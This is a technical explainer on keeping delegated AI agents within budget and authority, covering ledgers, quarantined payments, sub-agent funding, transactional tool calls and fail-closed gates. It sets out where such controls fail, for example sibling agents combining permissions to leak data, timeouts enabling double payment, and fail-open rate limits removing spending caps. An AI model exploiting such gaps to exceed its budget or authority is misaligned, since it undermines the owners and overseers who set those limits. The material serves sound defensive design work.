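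Suppose Ana's parent agent has $60 left and gives each of two sub-agents permission to make one payment of up to $60 to a data supplier. Each permission is narrower than the parent's, and neither exceeds the remaining money, but together they allow $120. Several sub-agents can hold the same permission without broadening it, but each dollar can be spent only once. AOS therefore also requires that the combined budgets of concurrent sub-agents fit within the parent's remaining budget, and that the accounting be atomic.

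Sub-agents' permissions still need narrowing when the money is divided, because a sub-agent with $10 and all of its parent's permissions can spend the $10 on anything the parent could buy. Neither measure controls what sub-agents can do together. In another example from Zhu and Wang, one sibling can read sensitive data and another can send data to an outside address, so together they can leak data that neither could leak alone. Zhu and Wang's design requires a single grant to cover the complete action, including the data and its destination.

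### Copying an allowance or moving part of it

If a parent agent with $100 tells two sub-agents that each may spend $60, it has copied an allowance. To move the allowance instead, the system subtracts $60 from the parent's balance in the same atomic step that credits the sub-agent. The parent then has $40 and can't promise the same $60 again.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, state the allocation rule. If a parent has *R* and gives its children shares *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, then

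*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *R*

The rule applies separately to each resource, such as money, tokens or web searches. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for coordination and surprises, and returning what a sub-agent doesn't use to the parent. With $100, the parent might keep $10 and give three sub-agents $30 each. If one finishes after spending $18, it returns $12, and the parent then has $22 to give out.

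The paper tested the rule on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents with a combined limit of 100,000 tokens. The agents' shares never added up to more than that limit. But in one trial, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor checks only between actions. The paper still reports no violations, since the rule limits only what the parent agent gives out. Limiting what the child agents use requires reserving the most tokens each call could use before it runs.

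The inequality also works only if every share is zero or more. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library that controls which tools an agent can use at each stage of a task, splits a budget by subtracting the child's share from the parent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative shares, so splitting −$50 from a $100 budget left the parent with 100 − (−50) = $150. This split satisfies the allocation rule because the shares sum to −$50, which is less than $100. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. The library also prevents a parent with a limited amount of a resource from giving a child an unlimited amount of it.

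Eisenach and colleagues proved in Lean that the total a tree of agents can spend stays within the budget at its root. The proof covers one batch of loans from parents to children. Later loans and returns would need a further argument, and a correct division can fail when children return what they borrowed.

### A grant of two payments that pays three times

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how. A parent may make two payments and gives one each to sub-agents A and B:

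| Event | Parent | A | B | Recorded as used | Actual payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent divides the grant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its payment and sends it, but the reply gets lost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After a timeout, the controller refunds A's payment to the parent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The parent gives the refund to B, which pays again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
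| A's original payment completes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The four ledger columns add up to two in every row, so an audit of the ledger wouldn't catch the error. An idempotency key wouldn't have stopped the third payment either, because A and B made different payments with different keys. The mistake was treating a timeout as proof that A's payment had failed.

### Six places for the money

The repair is a ledger that keeps uncertain payments in a category of their own. For each grant, it maintains the equation

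Available + Transit + Reserved + Quarantined + Committed + Forfeited = Issued

Ana's $100 might be divided like this:

| Category | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Available | $25 | An agent holds it and may spend it |
| Transit | $10 | One agent has sent it and the recipient hasn't accepted it, so neither can spend it |
| Reserved | $5 | It belongs to a payment that the system has not yet released |
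| Quarantined | $20 | The payment may have gone out, but its result is unknown |
| Committed | $30 | A verified receipt shows that the money was charged |
| Forfeited | $10 | An administrator has given up on finding out what happened, so no agent may use it again |

The amounts measure permission to spend, so a forfeited $10 may still be in Ana's bank account. The equation holds separately for dollars, calls and any other resource, and agents can't exchange one for another without specific authority. The equation also shows how much of the budget is tied up by uncertainty, which a check that spending is below $100 wouldn't show.

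A ledger can balance and still omit a real payment, as happens in the trace. Zhu and Wang therefore also require exactly one ledger operation to account for each real effect. Confirmed charges plus the maximum possible cost of all unresolved and forfeited operations must stay within the issued amount.

In the trace, A's payment would have moved to quarantine before it left the system. The timeout would have had no effect, and B would not have had a second payment to make.

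### From splitting to settlement

When the parent and child share a database, a single transaction splits the budget between them. If they use different databases, the parent's side removes the money, records it as in transit and sends a signed certificate to the child's side. A shared record of the transfer starts as pending and can change only once, by compare-and-swap, to accepted or cancelled. If the certificate arrives twice, the child's side finds the account it already created and doesn't add the money again.

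For each payment, the sub-agent's ledger reserves the maximum charge and, as in AID-Guard, stores the exact request in an outbox in the same transaction. The stored request includes the epoch.

Dispatch needs a second transaction, which moves the money from reserved to quarantined and signs a permit for the request. Only then does the software send the request. The sink, which the paper calls a gateway, accepts a new request only with a valid permit. If the software crashes after the transaction but before sending, the money stays in quarantine even though none was spent. Sending first would be worse, because a crash could leave a real payment with no money set aside for it.

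During recovery, the ledger can return a reserved amount at once if the outbox proves that the software never released the request. It can't immediately return a quarantined amount, so it queries the sink to find out what happened.

At settlement, the ledger applies the sink's signed receipt once. In the paper's example, an operation reserves $10 and three calls, and the receipt shows a charge of $7.30 and one call. The ledger commits those amounts and returns $2.70 and two calls. A second copy of the receipt has no effect, and the ledger rejects a different receipt that claims $8.20.

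As in AID-Guard, returning the full amount requires proof that the request had no effect and a fence that blocks the request if it arrives late. Without a receipt or such proof, the money stays in quarantine until an administrator forfeits it. If a receipt arrives after that, the ledger records it, but the full amount stays forfeited.

### Taking money back from a lost sub-agent

Suppose a sub-agent with a $60 allowance disappears after spending $20, with another $15 in quarantine and $25 available. The controller raises the epoch in the ledger and at every sink. If the sub-agent returns with its old epoch, the sinks reject its new payments, but payments they accepted before the change can still finish.

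The ledger has to settle or forfeit the $15 and resolve any pending transfers before it can close the old account and move the $25 to a successor. A new epoch alone doesn't release any money. Raising the epoch only in the ledger would be unsafe, because the old sub-agent could still pay through a sink that had not received the new epoch.

This is slower than refunding a silent sub-agent, and a sink that never responds can tie up part of Ana's budget indefinitely. The protocol uses this approach anyway because it prevents the third payment.

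### Branches that hold the same money

Two sub-agents often pass their work to a third, such as a reviewer. If both report a remaining budget of $40, the reviewer might conclude that it has $80, although both reports may refer to the same $40.

Zhu and Wang treat a budget as a set of individual units, as if each cent had a serial number. The ledger combines two accounts only if both are current, come from the same original grant and have no units in common. It closes both accounts in the same transaction that opens the combined one. An implementation can store ranges of units instead of listing every cent.

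Receiving another agent's work doesn't transfer that agent's allowance. A reviewer can read reports from ten agents and still have no budget until one of them transfers part of its allowance to the reviewer.

### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang proved by hand that the protocol keeps the ledger balanced, that no group of sub-agents holds more than it received, and that real charges stay within the grant. The last result depends on all the conditions below except the one about adapters, which is needed to apply the proofs to actual software:

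| Assumption | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a grant or an account | A forged account adds money |
| Each database makes its changes durably and atomically | A crash duplicates or loses part of a balance |
| The issuer creates each grant once, and recorded decisions never change | A transfer counts as both accepted and cancelled |
| The system correctly identifies each effect | The ledger confuses two different purchases |
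| Sinks recognize repeated requests and reject old epochs | A retry or a former owner pays again |
| No operation can cost more than its reservation | Charges exceed the budget while the ledger balances |
| Receipts and proofs of no effect are complete and consistent | The ledger releases money for a payment that happened |
| Adapters between protocols preserve every relevant field | The running software differs from the proven design |
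| Every protected effect passes through the ledger and sink | An agent with its own credentials spends outside the budget |

The assumptions about sinks are the hardest to meet because they depend on other companies. If a payment service issues receipts but can't confirm that a request failed, the ledger can stay safe, but money held for requests with unknown outcomes may never return to the allowance. If the only evidence is an agent's own report, the ledger can balance its internal records but can't guarantee that they match real spending.

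### Model checks, crashes and broken variants

A model checker explores every state that a small model of a design can reach. Zhu and Wang used the model checker TLC on a settlement model with two units of budget, two actors and two epochs. It found 16,592 distinct states and no violation. A separate JavaScript program found the same number of states. A second model, with four units and four accounts, covered splitting and joining and had 21 states and no violation.

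The researchers then deliberately broke the rules. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, TLC found an unsafe refund within four steps, and the JavaScript program then found a late payment with no money set aside for it. In the joining model, they let old return certificates stand in for current accounts and removed the check for shared units. The four units then appeared eight times. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the test doesn't show whether either one alone would have caused the duplication.

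The prototype for the crash tests had two processes and separate SQLite databases for the ledger and the sink. The tests covered ten scenarios and killed processes nine times, including just before and just after the main database commits. A separate program checked the saved states and found no violation, but it flagged the variant that refunded after a timeout. The median request took about 10 to 12 milliseconds in each scenario, on one machine with no outside payment service.

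The tests best support recovery from lost replies and crashes. The SQLite prototype didn't transfer money between ledgers or join accounts, so those features, which matter most for sub-agents, were tested only in small models. The settlement models also assign each unit a single location by construction, so they could not have revealed a unit in two places. The researchers have not released the software, so others can't repeat the tests.

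### Creating and funding a sub-agent

These mechanisms can be combined for Ana's request. The parent has $100 and two sub-agents, and Ana approves a third with $60. The new sub-agent should receive no authority until its place, money and configuration are all secure. The procedure has four steps, and each uses the record c-88 to identify the creation.

First, the gate reserves the place and the money in one transaction:

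```
begin transaction
    UPDATE approvals
    SET    state = 'in use', creation = 'c-88'
    WHERE  id = 'r-301' AND state = 'unused'
      AND  digest = (digest of this request)

    UPDATE parents
    SET    places_free = places_free - 1,
           available   = available - 60
    WHERE  id = 7 AND grant_live
      AND  places_free >= 1 AND available >= 60

    if either command changed no row: cancel and refuse
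    record c-88 as 'reserved', with one place and $60
commit
```

Second, the gate asks the agent runtime to create the sub-agent in an inactive state, using c-88 as the idempotency key. The sub-agent has a configuration but no credentials, and every sink rejects it.

Third, the ledger moves the $60 from the reservation to the sub-agent's account. The account stays locked while its owner is inactive.

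Fourth, another transaction activates the sub-agent. It checks that Ana's approval and the parent's grant are still live, that the configuration matches the approved one and that the account contains $60. It then marks c-88 as active and the approval as used. The runtime starts the sub-agent and gives it credentials with the current epoch only after that. Withdrawing the approval or the grant changes the same database, so it takes effect either before activation, causing activation to fail, or after it.

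Each step can fail without creating an extra sub-agent or losing track of the money:

| Step | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Reserve | The database undoes both updates. If only the reply got lost, the gate finds c-88 and continues |
| Create | The place and $60 stay reserved. The gate repeats the request with the same key and gets the same inactive sub-agent |
| Fund | The ledger moves all $60 or none of it, so the gate can read the account and repeat the step if necessary |
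| Activate | The sub-agent stays inactive with its account locked. If only the reply got lost, c-88 shows that it is active |

To abandon the creation, the gate changes c-88 to "cancelled" by compare-and-swap. Activation must update the same record, so only one of the two can succeed. If cancellation succeeds, the ledger can return the $60 at once, even if the runtime has not replied, because a sub-agent that appears late can never become active. The gate should free the place only when the runtime confirms that it has deleted the sub-agent and will reject late requests for c-88. The approval stays attached to the cancelled record, so another attempt needs new approval from Ana.

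Funding an outside wallet takes longer to undo. The sub-agent stays inactive until the transfer is final. If the gate cancels before then, the $60 stays quarantined until the money comes back or the gate has the same proof of failure it requires for any blockchain transfer.

Once the sub-agent is active, Ana can no longer cancel its creation. She has to retire it by raising its epoch at every sink, resolving its open payments and then returning the remaining allowance to the parent.

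## Transactions around an agent's tool calls

Ana's new sub-agent stays inactive until its place, money and configuration are secure, because one ledger coordinates every step. But most tasks involve services that share no ledger. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 for a trip that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Reserving the money first would have prevented this. But the traveler wants both bookings or neither, and reserving the money wouldn't help if the hotel turned out to be full after the agent had bought the flight.

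### Commit, abort and two-phase commit

A database transaction either commits all its changes or aborts and restores the old values. While it runs, isolation limits how far other transactions can disturb it. The database can do this because it controls all the data involved, whereas an agent's runtime can't restore an airline's records.

Two-phase commit extends the idea to several databases or services:

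1. A coordinator asks each participant to prepare. A participant that can complete its part stores the change durably, locks whatever the change needs and answers yes.
2. If every answer is yes, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells each participant to finish. Otherwise it tells them all to abort.

In two-phase commit, a participant that has voted yes can no longer commit or abort on its own. If the coordinator then crashes, an airline, for example, has to keep the seat locked until it learns the decision. Few companies would let a stranger's software lock their stock this way, especially when an agent may take minutes between steps.

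Ordinary web interfaces and email servers have no prepare step. Trofimov and Novikov argue that without one, a runtime can't release several irreversible effects atomically. If it crashes after the first effect, it may be unable to complete the rest or undo the first.

The Model Context Protocol, the common interface for agent tools, doesn't fill this gap. It defines four yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, may destroy data, is safe to repeat or reaches outside systems. No hint can describe a prepare step, a way to look up an outcome or an action that undoes the call. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers listed in the protocol's official registry. About 74% of the tools set at least one hint, but one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools, and without that publisher the share falls to 53%. A tool can offer stronger features through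 its own input format, but developers then have to learn them tool by tool.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside services accept a transaction identifier, keep writes tentative until the caller confirms them, and let a write depend on the data the agent read. The services would also declare how to reverse each operation and provide low-overhead private copies of their data for agents to experiment on. Like card holds, tentative writes need a time limit. A short limit cancels legitimate long tasks, while a long one keeps seats and stock unavailable to other buyers.

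### Sagas and their weaknesses

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, which need no prepare step. A saga splits a long transaction into steps that commit separately, and pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If the third step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the second step and then the first.

*AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which undoing effects with compensating actions is weaker than a database transaction. Other parties can see an effect before the software undoes it. Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensating action. A compensating action that does exist restores the earlier state only roughly, and it may contain errors of its own.

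Other people can also react before the agent reverses an action. If a supplier starts work on an offer that the agent later withdraws, the withdrawal doesn't undo the supplier's work. If the agent issues a refund because a payment's outcome is unknown, it may refund a payment that never happened, so the compensating action should first check whether the payment took place.

Compensation comes too late for a gate even when it works, because an unauthorized payment has already gone through and the owner depends on the recipient's bank or a refund policy to get the money back.

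A saga can also fail when the program running it crashes. Heisterberg and colleagues tested a trip-booking program with simulated travel services. When they killed the program in the middle of a call, the saga inside it stopped too and ran no compensating actions. AtomicFaaS records each call in an outside log before forwarding it, and a separate service runs the compensating actions. With AtomicFaaS, no effects were left behind in any tested failure. It increased the time for a run of six calls from 51 to 57 milliseconds, but when processing power was the limit, it reduced the sustainable rate from 500 to 300 requests per second.

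If the program crashes during a booking and the cancellation needs a number from the lost reply, AtomicFaaS can't cancel the booking even with the outside log, so it reports the booking for a person to resolve.

### Sorting effects by how they can be undone

Software can avoid some compensation by delaying effects until the whole task is ready. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in February, uses a trip booking to show which effects can wait. The table adds a saved itinerary to its example:

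| Effect | While the agent works | If the task commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving an itinerary file | Atomix holds the change back | It saves the file | It discards the change |
| Refundable flight hold | The hold takes effect at once | The hold stands | It cancels the hold |
| Hotel with a cancellation fee | The booking takes effect at once | The booking stands | It cancels the room, but the traveler pays the fee |
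| Confirmation email | Atomix holds the email back | It sends the email | It never sends the email |

Sending the email can't be undone, but it can wait because the agent doesn't need an answer to finish the task. The agent receives only a notice that the email is queued.

Irreversible actions are harder to handle when the agent needs their results. An agent can't delay buying a non-refundable ticket if the next step requires the ticket number, and a negotiating agent has to send an offer to get a reply. The runtime can reduce the risk by putting such actions as late as possible, after most of the steps that might fail.

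### How Atomix settles a task

Atomix separates running a tool from settling its effect, which means accepting the effect as final. For the trip, it works as follows:

1. The agent calls its tools. For each tool, a short piece of code called an adapter records what the call reads or changes and which kind of effect it has. The reservations go through, while the email waits.
2. Once no calls are outstanding, the orchestrator, which schedules the agents' work, seals the transaction. Its list of resources can no longer grow, and Atomix aborts it if a late call tries to add one.
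3. The transaction waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished.
4. Atomix checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it aborts the transaction and retries with fresh data.
5. An optional test supplied by the application can still reject the result. If it passes, Atomix applies the delayed changes, sends the email and accepts the reservations as final.

If the transaction aborts, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

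The third step uses a frontier for each resource, which marks how far work on that resource has progressed. Transactions have numbers in a fixed order. The orchestrator moves a frontier to *e* only after every transaction that uses the resource and has a number below *e* has committed or aborted. If *R*(*T*) is the sealed set of resources for transaction *T*, then *T*, with number *e*, may commit only when

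frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

Suppose transaction 7 cancels an order while transaction 8 is set to change the order's delivery address. Transaction 8 waits for 7 to finish. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since 8 read it, and the retry starts from the cancelled order. A transaction on a different order doesn't have to wait.

Without the seal, a transaction could commit too soon because its list was incomplete. For example, the agent could add the hotel after Atomix had checked only the flight, and Atomix would not have checked for earlier work on the hotel.

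Hotels see reservations made through Atomix immediately, even though other transactions under Atomix have to wait. Atomix can't release two emails atomically. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which one it sent.

### Tests of Atomix

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery on retail tasks from τ-bench, with an agent running on GPT-4.1. They made 10% or 30% of tool calls fail, including calls that failed after the effect had occurred. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent finished the task and left no duplicates or unwanted effects. Each percentage comes from 30 tasks:

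| Method | Clean success with 10% failures | With 30% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% |
| Tentative writes with confirmation | 40% | 3% |
| Saga | 37% | 7% |
| No transaction | 27% | 0% |

Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by only one task at the higher failure rate, so this test doesn't show that Atomix recovers better. Atomix did better at preventing unwanted emails, which can't be reversed. In 500 trials where the task should have aborted, Atomix sent no emails, checkpoint replay sent 200 and the saga sent 400. Every method sent all 500 emails that should have gone out.

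In another test, four agents worked on the same order. Without coordination, they committed about five conflicting changes per run. Locking the order separately for each call barely helped, because the lock was free while the agent planned its next step. Locking it for the whole workflow prevented every conflict but added an average wait of 112 milliseconds. Atomix also prevented every conflict and recorded no waiting, although this measure excludes work it had to repeat.

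The hardest test combined conflicts, failures and irreversible confirmations. With 30% failures, Atomix had no errors in 65% of runs, compared with 62–63% for workflow locks, optimistic checking and tentative writes. These differences could be due to chance. The saga had no errors in 24% of runs, and uncoordinated agents had none in 17%. Atomix's advantage over the best alternatives is therefore more in convenience than in safety. An adapter takes about 17 lines of code, compared with about 50 for a tool with tentative writes, and Atomix adds about seven microseconds to each step.

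The experiment tested versions of each method written for it, not the products that use those methods. Atomix ran in a single process, so the results don't cover failures between servers.

The protection also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. When the researchers labeled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. When they made the lists of affected resources too narrow, 66 of 200 trials broke a rule. Lists that are too broad only cause unnecessary waiting.

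Dependencies are easy to overlook. In a coding example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent removes a stored value that another agent's debugging code still reads. The plan doesn't list this dependency, so the combined program fails its tests even though each agent completes its task.

### How Cordon checks the whole task

Atomix checks whether a task's effects can safely settle, but leaves it to the application to decide whether the task is acceptable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) makes that decision part of the transaction. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message for a team channel. Each step looks routine, but together they may send the secret to people who shouldn't have it.

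In the first phase, preparation, Cordon makes file changes in a private copy of the workspace and puts external actions in an outbox. It also records which results contributed to later ones, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the log, even if the key's exact text has disappeared.

The second phase validates the task as one unit. Cordon examines the staged changes, the pending messages, their origins and the agent's authority. The rule is

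commit(*s*, *t*) only if Allowed(*s*, *C*ₜ), where *C*ₜ = (*I*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Here *s* is an effect, *t* is the time it becomes final, and *I*ₜ, *A*ₜ and *P*ₜ are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at that time. A person's approval must name one object, action, destination and time window.

If validation succeeds, Cordon writes a list of the changes it is about to make and checks that the staged files still match it. It then moves the files into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If validation fails, Cordon discards the private copy and cancels the messages. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

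### Tests of Cordon

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, such as writing to a sensitive configuration file through an ordinary helper command or deleting too many files. A plain agent completed the risky effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them, while defenses modeled on existing products stopped 14, detected another five too late and missed 26.

The 14 combines results from nine kinds of defense, each tested on only five cases, one for each kind of risk. The researchers designed the cases around violations that Cordon's rules describe, so Cordon's perfect score shows that it enforces these rules across several steps but gives little evidence about risks outside them.

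Cordon reduced task time by about a quarter, according to the paper's introduction, but this figure excludes the wait for approval. With that wait included, average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every request. It fell from 25.6 to 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected risky requests, because many tasks then ended early. On ordinary tasks from subsets of two standard benchmarks, the success rate rose from 87.5% to 90% on one and stayed at 100% on the other.

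Undoing local changes took a median of 4.2 milliseconds, and all 15 tasks could then continue. Resetting the workspace with Git left a median of 73 differences, and no task could continue. Also deleting the leftover files let 12 of the 15 continue.

### Keeping failed attempts out of the agent's memory

Undoing a failed attempt's file changes doesn't remove the attempt from the model's conversation, where it can influence the next step. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) treats each cycle of exploring data, running code and checking the result as a small transaction. If the check fails, the software discards the changes to the workspace, keeps the attempt's intermediate steps out of the agent's memory and tries again with feedback from the check.

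Part of the check uses a small second model to estimate how strongly the evidence supports the agent's code. The model calculates how probable the code is with and without the evidence. If the two probabilities are close, the code probably isn't based on what the agent found, and the software retries.

On 104 data-analysis tasks, Sun and colleagues' agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. In one subject area, letting failed attempts back into the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. The tasks required only analysis, so the experiment doesn't test payments or messages. A plausible explanation for a payment also wouldn't prove that Ana had authorized it.

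### Waiting for a lock or repeating the work

Atomix and workflow locks prevent the same conflicts but delay agents in different ways. With locking, an agent reserves the data before it starts, and other agents wait. With optimistic execution, all the agents start at once, the software checks for conflicts at the end, and any agent whose data has changed must repeat its work.

Suppose five agents each need 60 seconds to update one customer's file:

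| | Locks | Optimistic, every update conflicts | Optimistic, no conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last agent finishes after | 300 s | 300 s | 60 s |
| Total time spent waiting | 600 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Total work discarded | 0 s | 600 s | 0 s |

With locks, the agents wait 0, 60, 120, 180 and 240 seconds. In the worst optimistic case, one agent commits in each round and the others start again, so the software discards 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 attempts. If each attempt costs 50 cents in model fees, the useful work costs $2.50 and the discarded work another $5. Optimistic execution is attractive when conflicts are rare, but locks are cheaper when conflicts are common.

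Both methods did poorly in tests by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*. In one case, agent A replaced a faulty software version on three services while agent B created a trial copy of one of them. B could copy the faulty version just before A repaired it:

| Method | Total time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct result |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | The trial copy kept the faulty version |
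| Locks | 53.1 s | B waited about 21 s and had to start again |
| Optimistic execution | 63.7 s | B discarded about 32 s of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | B repaired only the affected part |

Locks caused repeated work here because each agent had locked data that the other needed. The software had to stop B and undo its changes to break this deadlock.

CoAgent sets a fixed order for the agents at the start. When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides what to repair. Tools whose effects can't be reversed must wait until every earlier agent has committed.

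Across ten workloads built to cause conflicts, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn. Locking was only 4% faster, while optimistic execution was 7% slower and used 83% more tokens. But in five of 100 trials, the notified model misjudged whether the change mattered. That may be acceptable for a trial copy that someone can fix, but a gate shouldn't rely on the model to detect that its permission or budget is gone. For a simple budget, a reservation avoids the problem.

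### Gaps that a transaction leaves open

A transaction can keep an agent from committing on data that has changed, stop an abandoned plan from sending its email, and undo most of a half-finished task, but it covers only calls that pass through the runtime. If an agent has its own credentials, or if an employee edits an order directly, the runtime may miss the change. Atomix's version numbers, for example, rise only when Atomix commits a write. Lyu and colleagues cite a system that reconstructed agents' reads from their web traffic and missed 74% of those reads in one coding workload.

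A transaction can also carry out a bad decision without error. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 tasks with invalid results, and it committed all 22. With an application test before the commit, it committed none. If Ana approves a payment to the wrong supplier, every step can succeed in the right order and still send the money to that supplier.

A gap remains when permissions are held in another system. Suppose Ana's company withdraws the agent's permission in its own sign-in system after Cordon validates a payment but before Cordon releases the payment from the outbox. Cordon's commit doesn't lock the sign-in system, so the payment can still go out unless the payment service checks the permission as it pays.

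Researchers have seldom tested rollback in cases where authority has lapsed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. None measured how well a system undoes a tool's effects after the authority for them has lapsed.

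## What a gate does when it cannot know

Every design so far depends on answers from other systems. The ledger supplies the balance, the approval service confirms that a grant is live, and the payment service returns a receipt. If one of these systems is down or slow, the gate still has to handle the agent's request without that answer. Failing closed means refusing the action. That works for a payment the agent hasn't sent yet, but it doesn't resolve what to do about a payment that may already have gone through.

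### A response for each unknown

Suppose Ana's agent wants to pay a supplier $60. Any of five problems can leave the gate without the information it needs:

| Problem | Safe response | What lets work continue |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger is unreachable, so the balance is unknown | Refuse, unless the agent holds a share of the budget that nobody else can spend | The ledger answers again |
| The approval has expired, so Ana may no longer agree | Refuse and ask Ana | A new approval |
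| The action doesn't match the approved one | Refuse and record both versions | The original request, or approval of the new one |
| The current policy version is unknown | Refuse, even if an older copy allows the payment | The gate loads the current policy and checks again |
| The outcome of an earlier payment is unknown | Keep its $60 charged and query the service, retrying only with the original key | A receipt, or proof that the payment had no effect and never will |

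When the ledger is unreachable, other workers may have spent money since the gate last read the balance. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore requires a disconnected agent to get a transfer or stop, and never to rely on an old total.

The protocol also gives each kind of refusal its own code, because the agent's next step depends on the reason. Retrying later makes sense if the ledger was unreachable, but it won't help if the action didn't match its approval. If the outcome of a payment is unknown, retrying with a new key could pay the supplier twice.

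### Actions that have already left

Refusing a new payment has no outside effect. Once a payment may have reached the service, the gate can no longer refuse it and can only decide how the ledger treats the $60. The ledger must keep the $60 charged until the outcome is known, even if Ana's approval has since expired or the policy has changed.

Zhu and Wang's ledger separates reserved money, whose payment request has not been sent, from quarantined money, whose request may have been sent. If the ledger labeled both "pending", it would still balance, but a routine job that released old pending amounts could make $60 available again while a real payment of that money was in progress.

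If an agent stops a model's answer partway through, the provider may still charge for the part already generated, so cancelling a request doesn't prove that it cost nothing. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the call into chunks and reserving money for each one, so that stopping early leaves only the current chunk's charge unresolved.

### Failing closed is a setting

Widely used infrastructure lets operators choose what happens when a check fails, and the defaults differ. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of computers, can send each proposed change to an outside service called an admission webhook, which allows or refuses it. Envoy, a proxy that forwards requests between services, can similarly query another service through two filters. The external authorization filter checks whether a request is allowed, and the rate-limit filter checks whether there have been too many requests.

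| Check | Setting and default | Result if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhook | `failurePolicy: Fail` | Kubernetes refuses the change |
| Envoy external authorization | `failure_mode_allow: false` | Envoy refuses the request |
| Envoy rate limit | `failure_mode_deny: false` | Envoy lets the request through |

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives a webhook ten seconds to respond by default and treats a longer delay as a failure, which blocks the change unless the failure policy is set to `Ignore`. Envoy's *External Authorization* has a setting that admits requests after a failed check, and its *Rate limit* has one that refuses them. Both settings default to "false", so *External Authorization* refuses the request and *Rate limit* admits it.

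An operator who used the rate-limit filter to cap an agent's purchases would therefore have no cap during an outage. The cap could also disappear under heavy load, because a burst of requests might slow the rate-limit service beyond the default timeout, which Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)* sets at 20 milliseconds. Another setting refuses a chosen share of requests during an outage. Refusing half may suit web traffic, but the other half of an agent's purchases would still go unchecked. Both filters count the requests they let through after a failure, so operators can at least set an alarm on that count.

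Products built on these systems can change the defaults. Gatekeeper, a policy tool for Kubernetes, uses `Ignore`. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, which covers version 3.17, a later audit should find anything that got through. Relying on an audit is reasonable for a badly configured program, which someone can correct, but an audit can't reverse a payment.

Failing open can be safe at an early step if a later one fails closed. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends `Ignore` for webhooks that modify requests, because their downtime would otherwise block changes that comply with the rules. A separate check then enforces the policy on the final version. Similarly, an agent gate could skip an early preview during an outage as long as the sink still rejected anything it couldn't verify.

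A fail-closed setting has no effect if the check never runs. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-5793* would load policies from files so that the server couldn't handle requests before its policies were active. Envoy warns that a step after the authorization filter can change a request's route, so the request may reach a service whose access rules were never checked.

### Why two disconnected gates can't share the last $60

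Suppose Ana's company runs one copy of the gate in an eastern data center and another in a western one. Her budget has $60 left, both copies have that figure, and then the connection between them fails. Zhu and Wang proved that no protocol can leave both copies free to spend the $60 and also keep the total within the budget. The proof compares three possible cases:

1. Only the eastern copy receives a request for $60. It hears nothing from the west. If it has to keep working during the outage, it must approve.
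2. Only the western copy receives a request for $60. By the same reasoning, it must approve.
3. Both copies receive a request. The eastern copy has exactly the same information as when it alone received one, so it approves. So does the western copy, and together they spend $120.

Neither copy can tell whether the other has spent the money, because it receives no message either way. Better software doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that nothing crashes and every record is accurate.

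Random choices don't help either. If the eastern copy approves with probability *p* and the western copy independently with probability *q*, both approve with probability *pq*, which is zero only if one of them never approves. The copies could share the result of a coin toss before the connection fails, but that would assign the $60 to one of them in advance.

The same reasoning shows what a safe design can do. Let *e* be the most that the eastern copy would approve without hearing from the west, and *w* the most that the western copy would approve without hearing from the east. Both could approve their maximum during the same outage, so a remaining budget of *R* is safe only if

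*e* + *w* ≤ *R*

The values *e* and *w* are allotments, even if the designers never thought of them that way. With $60 left, the company could choose among these:

| East | West | During an outage |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | The east can pay $60 and the west refuses everything |
| $30 | $30 | Both can make small payments, but neither can pay $60 |
| $0 | $0 | Both refuse until the connection returns |

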